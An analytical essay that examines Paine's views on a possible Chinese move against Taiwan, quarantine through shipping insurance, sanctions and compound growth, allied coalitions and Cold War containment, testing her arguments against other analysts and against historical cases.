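### Mahan's list applied to China

Paine ended the lecture by going through Mahan's six prerequisites for maritime power.

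| Prerequisite | Paine's verdict on China in 2025 | How well it holds |
|---|---|---|
| A surrounding ocean | No; it has too many land neighbours | Well |
| Dense inland transport | Improving | Too grudging; China has the world's longest high-speed rail network |
| Reliable access to the open sea | No; narrow seas are in the way | Well, in a war with the United States and its allies |
| Dense coastal population | Yes | Well |
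| An economy driven by commerce | Less than under Deng, because Xi favours politically connected firms | Doubtful; China is still the largest exporter of goods |
| Stable government that supports trade and a navy | No; Xi has made himself ruler for life | Partly; the succession is a weakness, but the Party has paid for a growing navy for decades |

The list is a guide to which countries can protect their trade and fight across distant oceans. A war over Taiwan would require much less of China's navy, so China could win one even if it failed Mahan's test. The strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest, and an invasion fleet could cross it under the protection of aircraft and missiles based on the mainland.

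### Taiwan's ports and fuel

Taiwan's open-ocean coast helps it less than Paine's argument implies, because most of the island's cargo capacity is on the side facing China. Kaohsiung, the largest port, is in the south-west, Taichung is on the west coast, and Taipei's port and Keelung are in the north. Mountains separate the smaller eastern harbours, such as Hualien, from most of the population. Britain in 1940, by contrast, could bring convoys into Liverpool and Glasgow, on the side away from Germany.

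Taiwan also depends more on imports than wartime Britain did. It buys about 95 per cent of its energy abroad and, as ASPI's *Quarantine* notes, much of its food. Its main fuel for electricity is liquefied natural gas, which arrives at terminals on the west and north-west coasts that can store only enough for days. In Paine's precedent, Taiwan most resembles Britain, which nearly starved.

China may be able to exploit this without sinking any ships. *Markets close strait before missiles fire*, Tang's July 2026 article for the Center for International Maritime Security (CIMSEC), describes a quarantine that works through insurance. China's coast guard announces inspections in the name of safety or customs. A committee of London insurers then lists the strait as dangerous, and insurers raise their prices or withdraw cover. Shipping contracts and ship mortgages require insurance, so shipowners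 send their vessels elsewhere even though no one has ordered them to.

Tang's example is the Persian Gulf in 2026. Insurers stopped covering ships there against war risks, and within days tanker transits fell from 138 to under eight. He says this happened without any missiles. But CIMSEC's *The Insurance Chokepoint* describes Iran as also contesting the Strait of Hormuz by force, so the fall in traffic doesn't show the effect of insurance alone. A nonviolent quarantine of Taiwan would probably take longer to work.

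Tang does not discuss Paine, but his scenario exposes a gap in her policy. She explains how to punish China after it takes Taiwan, but not how to keep Taiwan supplied while China puts pressure on it. Tang proposes that Washington arrange in advance to cover the losses that private insurers will not. Within weeks of the start of the Gulf crisis, the United States announced a similar reinsurance scheme, later worth $40 billion.

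A quarantine would also make sanctions harder to organise. RUSI's *Threats to Maritime Trade are Spreading to the Indo-Pacific* points out that Beijing could call it a domestic matter, and Beijing has been passing laws to support that position since 2021. Lawfare adds that a plausible pretext, such as a search for drug ingredients, would make it harder for Washington to assemble a coalition. Paine's threat applies much more clearly after an invasion has visibly ruined cities than after a month of customs checks.

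China is already practising for a quarantine east of Taiwan, the side of the island that Paine considers hard to reach. It has probably kept coast guard ships there continuously since 1 June 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The PRC Normalizes “Law Enforcement” East of Taiwan* (2026). In June, Chinese officials there radioed at least three foreign cargo ships to ask where they were going. China has used two coast guard ships at a time, which is too few to seal the coast, and a real quarantine would need many more, much closer in. But many shipping companies would probably obey Chinese orders because they avoid risk.

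Taiwan counted 294 Chinese military flights around the island in November 2026, the most in any month that year but 27 per cent fewer than in November 2025 (Connell, 2026, *Strait Snapshot, November 2026 Update*). China announced no named exercise that month. Yang (2026), in *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, judged that China's increased activity in October and November was probably several overlapping operations, not one coordinated exercise.

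### Could an invasion succeed?

In 2023 Paine questioned where China could send its large army and whether it would fight well overseas. By September 2025 she allowed that China might be able to take Taiwan, but perhaps only as "glowing embers". She expects the island's advanced chip factory to be the first casualty. Losing it would make Taiwan less valuable to Beijing, but Beijing claimed the island long before Taiwan made chips.

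The military evidence supports her later caution. In *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military*, Shugart (2026) argued in August that China has a plausible but not assured path to success, even against the United States. China's navy has too few landing ships, but it has modified civilian ferries to launch amphibious armoured vehicles and built floating bridges to unload others without a port. Over roughly the past decade, China has built more than 400 hardened aircraft shelters, while the US Air Force has built 22 in the region. However, in *The Chinese Military Is Built for Politics, Not Fighting Wars*, Heath (2026) considers China's ability to outfight the United States seriously overstated. This disagreement is hard to settle because neither country has recently fought an enemy of equal strength at sea.

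Shugart does not address Paine either, but his figures weaken her comparison with Ukraine. Taiwan's president has proposed building about 200,000 drones over five years. Ukraine built more than 4 million in 2025 and planned 7 million for 2026, so Taiwan's five-year total equals about ten days of Ukraine's planned 2026 production. Ukraine can bring in parts overland from friendly countries, while China would try to cut off Taiwan's supplies. Drones could still help stop an invasion fleet, as Paine argues, but Taiwan would need far more of them before the fighting starts.

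### Would Beijing see the cost?

Sanctions are poorly suited to deterring the leaders Paine describes. By her account, the Party gives up growth when growth threatens its hold on power, and sanctions would mainly reduce growth. Patel asked whether the Party could survive a failed invasion followed by exclusion from world trade. Paine said she did not know, but pointed to North Korea, where the Kim family has stayed in power while its people starved. If the Party believes it could do the same, it has less reason to fear sanctions than she hopes.

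Patel also challenged Paine with her own concept of the "value of the object", which is what victory is worth to each side. He said that Taiwan is clearly worth more to China than to the United States. She did not dispute this, but answered with the costs of an invasion. A government that values the island so highly may accept decades of slower growth, especially since Xi is 73 and would not live to see most of them.

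Xi may also underestimate sanctions if officials are afraid to give him bad news. They may tell him that sanctions will be brief and that foreign companies will find ways around them. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is the closest test of whether threatening sanctions deters an invasion. Biden threatened severe sanctions beforehand and ruled out sending American troops. He also published intelligence about the Russian plans, which Paine praised for defeating Putin in the information war. Putin invaded anyway. One case cannot show that sanctions never deter. Xi has since seen many countries join the sanctions, but he has also seen Russia keep fighting for years.

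The preparations Paine recommends could therefore deter Xi more than the punishment she threatens. His advisers can argue about trade in twenty years, but they would find it harder to dismiss missiles, mines and large stocks of fuel on Taiwan, because those could make an invasion fail in its first weeks, while the leaders who ordered it were still in office.

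## How does she think the United States and its allies should compete with China?

Missiles, mines and stocks of fuel might keep China out of Taiwan, but they would not end the wider rivalry, which Paine expects to last for generations. In her *Foreign Affairs* essay, she recommends that the United States and its partners contain China and Russia, grow faster than they do, and wait, a strategy she believes won the first Cold War.

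Paine would wait and keep the conflict cold, because trying to settle it quickly could end in nuclear war. She would especially avoid fighting in places that are hard to supply by sea, where hostile neighbours are likely to interfere and most local people will not help. She thinks these conditions help explain the American failures in Afghanistan and Iraq.

In the meantime, she thinks the partners should sanction states that break international law and arm the countries those states attack. She would aid Ukraine for as long as it takes, as the West once armed the Afghans against the Soviet Union. Any state may rejoin the global order if it stops coveting its neighbours' land and helps to improve international institutions. She told Patel in 2023 that the brilliance of containment was to give an offender a "timeout" and welcome it back when it behaves, as other countries did with Germany and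 Japan.

Germany and Japan, however, rejoined the international order after total defeat and occupation. China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001 and Russia in 2012 without having been defeated or occupied, and by Paine's account both kept their continental outlook. A government can promise to respect borders, receive the benefits of membership and later break its promise.

The essay is also unclear about when sanctions on China should start. Paine grants that Beijing has not yet launched an outright war of aggression, but she accuses it of waging other kinds of war through predatory loans, hacking, limits on rare-earth exports, dams on rivers that its neighbours need, and fentanyl. If these offences justify shutting China out of trade now, the threat of doing so can no longer deter an attack on Taiwan. In her September 2025 session with Patel, she described a narrower policy, in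 which countries stop trading certain goods with China, such as war materiel, after it attacks. That would leave Beijing with more to lose by attacking.

### What allies add

Paine calls alliances "additive", meaning that each partner brings something the others lack. Her first example is Britain's long war against Napoleon. After losing the Battle of Trafalgar in 1805, Napoleon tried to ruin Britain by closing Europe's ports to its goods. Paine argues that this hurt France and its allies far more than it hurt Britain, because British merchants could sail to other markets. Russia kept trading with Britain, so Napoleon invaded. Britain meanwhile paid and armed Austria, Prussia and Russia, whose armies tied down most of the French forces. It sent its own troops to Spain and Portugal, where it could supply them by sea more easily than the French could supply theirs by land.

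As Paine says, Britain was the only great power in every coalition against France, which also means the others kept dropping out. For years Napoleon beat them separately. They defeated him in 1813–14, when they all attacked at once, and in the Treaty of Chaumont each promised to keep 150,000 men in the field and make no separate peace. British money had been available all along, so coordination explains much of their success.

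Paine makes the same point by comparing the two world wars. In the First World War, she counts only two conferences to coordinate the Allies, at Chantilly in December 1915 and November 1916, and only military chiefs attended. Germany could attack in the west in 1914, turn east in 1915 and go back west in 1916. In the Second, British and American staffs began planning together before the United States entered the war. They then set up a combined command, kept offices in each other's capitals and brought in civilian leaders to agree on war aims and postwar institutions. She leaves out that the earlier Allies also learned to coordinate. They created a Supreme War Council in late 1917, gave the French general Ferdinand Foch overall command the next spring and won that November, though by then American troops were arriving in large numbers.

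Wartime supply is the clearest example of what she means by additive. Imperial Russia had a huge army but too few weapons, and it did not finish the railways from its Pacific and Arctic ports until 1916 and 1917, too late to save the tsar. By Paine's figures, three-quarters of the Lend-Lease aid that the United States sent the Soviet Union in the Second World War travelled over those lines. The Soviets built plenty of aircraft but lacked high-octane fuel, which the Americans had. American trucks and locomotives moved the Red Army, and she credits canned pork with preventing a famine in the winter of 1942–43. When the Allies landed in Normandy, the Soviets were tying up 228 Axis divisions, compared with 58 in Italy and western Europe.

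Paine told Patel that Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated because Germany was the main enemy of all three, and that they predictably fell out once it was beaten. The Axis powers each had a different main enemy. Germany's was the Soviet Union, Italy's was Britain and Japan's was China. Japan did not sink the American supplies crossing the Pacific to Siberia, even though the Soviets were using them against Japan's ally Germany.

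By this standard, a coalition against China looks weak. Japan, Taiwan and the Philippines fear China most, but Poland's main fear is Russia and South Korea's is North Korea. European governments might join in sanctions, but they have little reason to make China their top priority.

The coalition also lacks a large army on China's borders. Jakub Grygiel argued in 2021 that the most significant great-power clashes happen on land, and Paine herself warned her audience not to dismiss "the importance of a big continental buddy". India and Vietnam are the obvious candidates, but both avoid formal alliances, and Russia is helping China. The lack of such an ally matters less if the aim is only to contain China, and Paine called the idea of invading it insane. Even without a treaty, India's mountain divisions already force China to keep troops and spend money on their shared border.

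### Sanctions and compound growth

Paine compares sanctions to chemotherapy, which may not remove a tumour but slows its growth. She distinguishes sanctions, which forbid particular transactions to punish an offender, from tariffs, which tax imports to protect domestic producers. She thinks sanctions can work even if some of the forbidden trade continues, because the loss compounds if they cut a country's growth by a percentage point or two each year.

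The table compares two economies that start at the same size, one growing at 3 per cent a year and the other at 1.5 per cent.

| Years | Growth at 3% | Growth at 1.5% | Slower economy is smaller by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3-fold | 1.2-fold | 14% |
| 25 | 2.1-fold | 1.5-fold | 31% |
| 50 | 4.4-fold | 2.1-fold | 52% |

In the September session, Paine guessed that if annual growth fell by two percentage points, an economy would take 75 years to double instead of 25. She was close, since doubling takes about 23 years at 3 per cent growth and 70 at 1 per cent.

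The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the damage to growth never ends. A country that loses markets usually suffers most in the first years, then finds other customers and suppliers. If growth fell to 1.5 per cent for ten years and then recovered to 3, the economy after fifty years would be 14 per cent smaller than if growth had never slowed, rather than 52 per cent smaller. To cause the larger loss, the coalition would have to keep denying its target new things, such as each generation of advanced technology. Paine does think sanctions work especially well on technology.

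China also starts from a higher growth rate. Paine wants its economy to grow more slowly than those of the United States and its partners, so that the threat shrinks relative to them. But if sanctions took 1.5 percentage points off China's official growth of about 5 per cent, its economy would still grow by about 3.5 per cent, faster than the 2.8 per cent in the United States in 2024. Sanctions of that size would slow China's gains but not reverse them, unless its growth also fell for other reasons.

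Patel doubted that a coalition would form, because China trades more with the world than the United States does and most countries would be giving up their largest trading partner. Paine replied that an attack on Taiwan would terrify China's neighbours and that supply chains would move out of China over about ten years, to places such as Vietnam and India. Her Napoleonic example partly supports Patel's view. Napoleon's blockade failed because it cost the countries enforcing it more than it cost Britain, which had customers elsewhere. China now has customers almost everywhere, but unlike Britain then, it could not protect its shipping against a stronger navy.

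Paine cites the difference between North and South Korea as evidence that the effects of sanctions accumulate. The Bank of Korea estimates that the average South Korean income is nearly thirty times the North Korean one. But losing two percentage points of growth a year for seventy years would produce only about a fourfold gap, so most of the difference must come from something else. Paine identified that other cause in 2023, when she told Patel that complete government control kills an economy and that South Korea had avoided it.

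The timing of the sanctions does not fit well either. The United States embargoed North Korea from 1950, but the North probably kept level with the South until around 1970. The North's economy collapsed in the 1990s after Soviet aid ended, and the United Nations did not impose sanctions until 2006. East Germany traded with West Germany and borrowed heavily from it, but still fell far behind. Sanctions have surely made North Korea poorer, but the Korean comparison cannot show by how much, and China's economy differs from North Korea's much more than South Korea's did in 1970.

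### How much did containment do?

In her essay, Paine attributes victory in the first Cold War to Western prosperity and a Soviet economic decline "of its own making". She is less sure of the cause in her lecture *Why Russia Lost the Cold War*, going through about a dozen explanations without choosing one. She had taken the same approach in a 2021 podcast talk, *Why the Soviet Union Lost the Cold War*.

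Several of the explanations involve actions by the West. Ronald Reagan's arms build-up strained the Soviet economy, which was one-seventh the size of the combined economies of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan. American submarines threatened Soviet submarines in Soviet home waters. In the Helsinki Accords of 1975, Moscow made human rights promises it never meant to keep, and dissidents across the Eastern bloc used them against their governments. Because Richard Nixon and Mao Zedong cooperated, Moscow had to garrison a second long border.

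The others concern what the Soviet Union did to itself or could not control. It let 20 to 40 per cent of its crops rot. Oil paid for up to 55 per cent of the state budget, and oil prices collapsed while Moscow was supporting poor client states in Africa and elsewhere. By 1990 the country faced about 76 ethnic revolts. Gorbachev loosened political control before repairing the economy, and the army did not shoot the demonstrators.

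Paine ends with two ways to read this list of causes. If any one of them would have been enough, the Soviet Union was going to fail anyway, and the West only needed to avoid a war until it did. If all of them were necessary, the West barely won. Soviet officials also disagreed about this. The second reading makes containment harder to repeat, because nobody can arrange a crash in oil prices or the rise of a leader like Gorbachev.

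Patel suggested that American foreign policy had been a sideshow and that capitalism won by producing more. Paine answered that the liberal economies of Europe and Japan needed protection before they could produce anything. This is her best argument for containment. It gave Western Europe and Japan decades of safety in which to grow rich, and people in the Eastern bloc could eventually see the result. But on her evidence, containment played a smaller part in the Soviet collapse. She says Soviet growth ran one to two points below American growth in the decade before Gorbachev, and she calls the compounded effect enormous. Over ten years that makes a gap of 9 to 18 per cent, which is serious but would not by itself destroy a state.

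China would be harder to outlast. The combined economy of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan is only about three times the size of China's at market exchange rates. China imports oil rather than depending on oil exports, and most of its firms respond to market prices. The comparison still supports Paine's advice to keep allies, because the American economy alone is only about one and a half times the size of China's. If the allies concentrate on growing richer together, as she recommends, they will be better off even if the Communist Party never falls.

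Her account of how the Cold War ended suggests that a coalition hoping to contain China should also know what it would offer a Chinese leader who wanted a settlement. As the Soviet economy fell apart, West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Kohl, paid Gorbachev 5 billion Deutschmarks when Gorbachev accepted German unification, then 15 billion after he agreed to a united Germany in NATO. Some of the money built flats for returning Soviet soldiers, so that they would be settling into homes rather than planning a coup. President George H. W. Bush took care not to gloat, for fear of bringing hardliners to power. Paine thinks this approach gave the countries of Eastern Europe twenty years to join Western institutions.

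### Keeping Russia and China apart

Paine worries that the United States could become the primary adversary of both Xi and Putin. She said in September 2025 that this had not happened yet. Putin was preoccupied with Ukraine, and Xi with Taiwan, India or Vietnam, at the other end of Eurasia, so they had little reason to coordinate. She warned in her October lecture that a world war might "superglue" them together.

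Paine uses the term "primary adversary" more loosely here than elsewhere. The United States is the main obstacle between Xi and Taiwan, so by her usual definition it is probably already his primary adversary. Containing China and Russia at the same time also gives them more reason to cooperate.

She expects China and Russia to fall out eventually because of their history, which was the subject of her doctoral research. Russia took land from a weak China in the treaties of 1858 and 1860 and later detached Outer Mongolia. She says China lost an area larger than the United States east of the Mississippi. In July 1964, three months before China tested its first atomic bomb, Mao said that China had not yet presented its bill for this territory. The two countries fought over a river island in 1969, and Moscow asked Washington whether it would object to a nuclear strike on China. Washington said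 it would. Paine concludes that Mao then understood that the Soviet Union was his primary adversary, which opened the way to his cooperation with Nixon.

China is now stronger than Russia, with about nine times its population and economic output. Siberia has the energy, minerals and, above all, water that China needs. Northern China has been draining its groundwater, and Siberia's Lake Baikal holds more than 20 per cent of the world's fresh surface water. Meanwhile, Putin is using up his army in Ukraine and leaving Siberia exposed.

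Patel asked why China would invade a nuclear power when it could buy what it wanted. "I never said it would do that," Paine replied. She expects Xi to demand better and better terms as Putin grows more desperate, until Russia depends on China much as North Korea does. Patel pointed out that North Korea has depended on China for decades without a break. Paine thinks Russians, who see themselves as Europeans, will eventually resent their dependence, but she does not know when. The old territorial claims are weaker than they were in 1964, because China and Russia settled their border in agreements signed between 1991 and 2004.

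A dependent Russia would help China in the meantime. Oil and gas that arrive by pipeline do not pass through narrow seas, and China would have little to fear from Western sanctions on its trade with Russia, because Moscow could not do without that trade. So two parts of Paine's programme conflict. Arming Ukraine wears Russia down, as she wants, but it also makes Putin more reliant on Xi. She may still be right to accept this, because abandoning Ukraine would reward the conquest that her programme is meant to discourage. American officials in the 1950s correctly predicted that Moscow and Beijing would turn on each other if they stayed allied long enough, but it took most of two decades.

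### Her criticism of Washington

By 2025 Paine thought the United States was damaging its own alliances. She objected to tariffs on trading partners, to berating friendly democracies, and to talk in Washington of absorbing Canada, seizing Greenland from Denmark and retaking the Panama Canal. At the least, she wrote, Canadians and Europeans would change where they shop and take holidays. At worst, the allies would form new partnerships without the United States, which could end up facing China, Russia, Iran and North Korea alone.

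She told Patel that cutting the State Department was "profoundly dangerous", because choosing the least bad option in foreign policy takes many experts. The department dismissed more than 1,300 employees in July 2025. Her lecture on the Soviet collapse took place that same month, according to an attendee's notes (valstechblog, *Lecture Notes*, 2025), although the podcast released it in December. She was therefore judging roughly the first six months of Trump's second term.

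She draws a warning from Japan, which fought China without allies in the 1930s. China was then a failed state, yet the war still wrecked Japan. China now has a far larger population and industrial base than the United States, so she asks why anyone would take it on alone. She writes in her essay that China has "nearly three times" as many people as the United States, but it has about four times as many (1.4 billion against roughly 340 million), which strengthens her point.

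She also criticised the cancellation of research grants, since she counts innovation among America's main advantages. In 2023 she asked Patel's technology audience to consider whether the tools they build favour dictatorships or democracies, and said she did not know the answer. Patel brought up AI and thought such effects were hard to predict. He suggested that China had fallen behind on language models because it was difficult to stop the models from criticising the Party. Chinese companies have since built the best openly released models, so censorship has held the companies back less than he expected.

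Supporters of Trump's policy have an economic argument that Paine does not answer. Stephen Miran, who became chairman of the president's Council of Economic Advisers in 2025, set it out in November 2024. He argued that foreign demand keeps the dollar too expensive and hurts American factories, while Washington also pays to defend many of the countries that benefit. Tariffs, in his view, could raise money, and the promise of lower ones could persuade allies to pay more of the cost of their defense. Paine acknowledges the problem Miran is addressing, that China's manufacturing base is much larger than America's. But taxing Canadian metal and Japanese parts raises costs for the factories he wants to help, and the United States is unlikely to match Chinese output without those countries.

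Trump's pressure on allies may have had some effect on their defence spending. In June 2025, after he demanded it, NATO's members agreed to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of GDP by 2035. If alliances are additive, higher spending by allies makes the alliance stronger. But fear of Russia also pushed them to spend more, and they may use the money to build forces that rely less on the United States.

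Emma Ashford of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, wants a more restrained foreign policy for a different reason. Her 2025 *Foreign Affairs* interview, *America Can't Escape the Multipolar Order*, starts from Secretary of State Marco Rubio's remark that a world with one dominant power was "an anomaly". Ashford has long argued that the United States should adapt to a world of several powers, leave most of Europe's defence to Europeans and work flexibly with countries that refuse to choose a side. Paine's programme depends on many of those countries choosing one, at least on sanctions. India is the hardest case, because it fears China but buys Russian oil. In August 2025 Washington raised its tariff on many Indian goods to 50 per cent, partly to punish India for those purchases.
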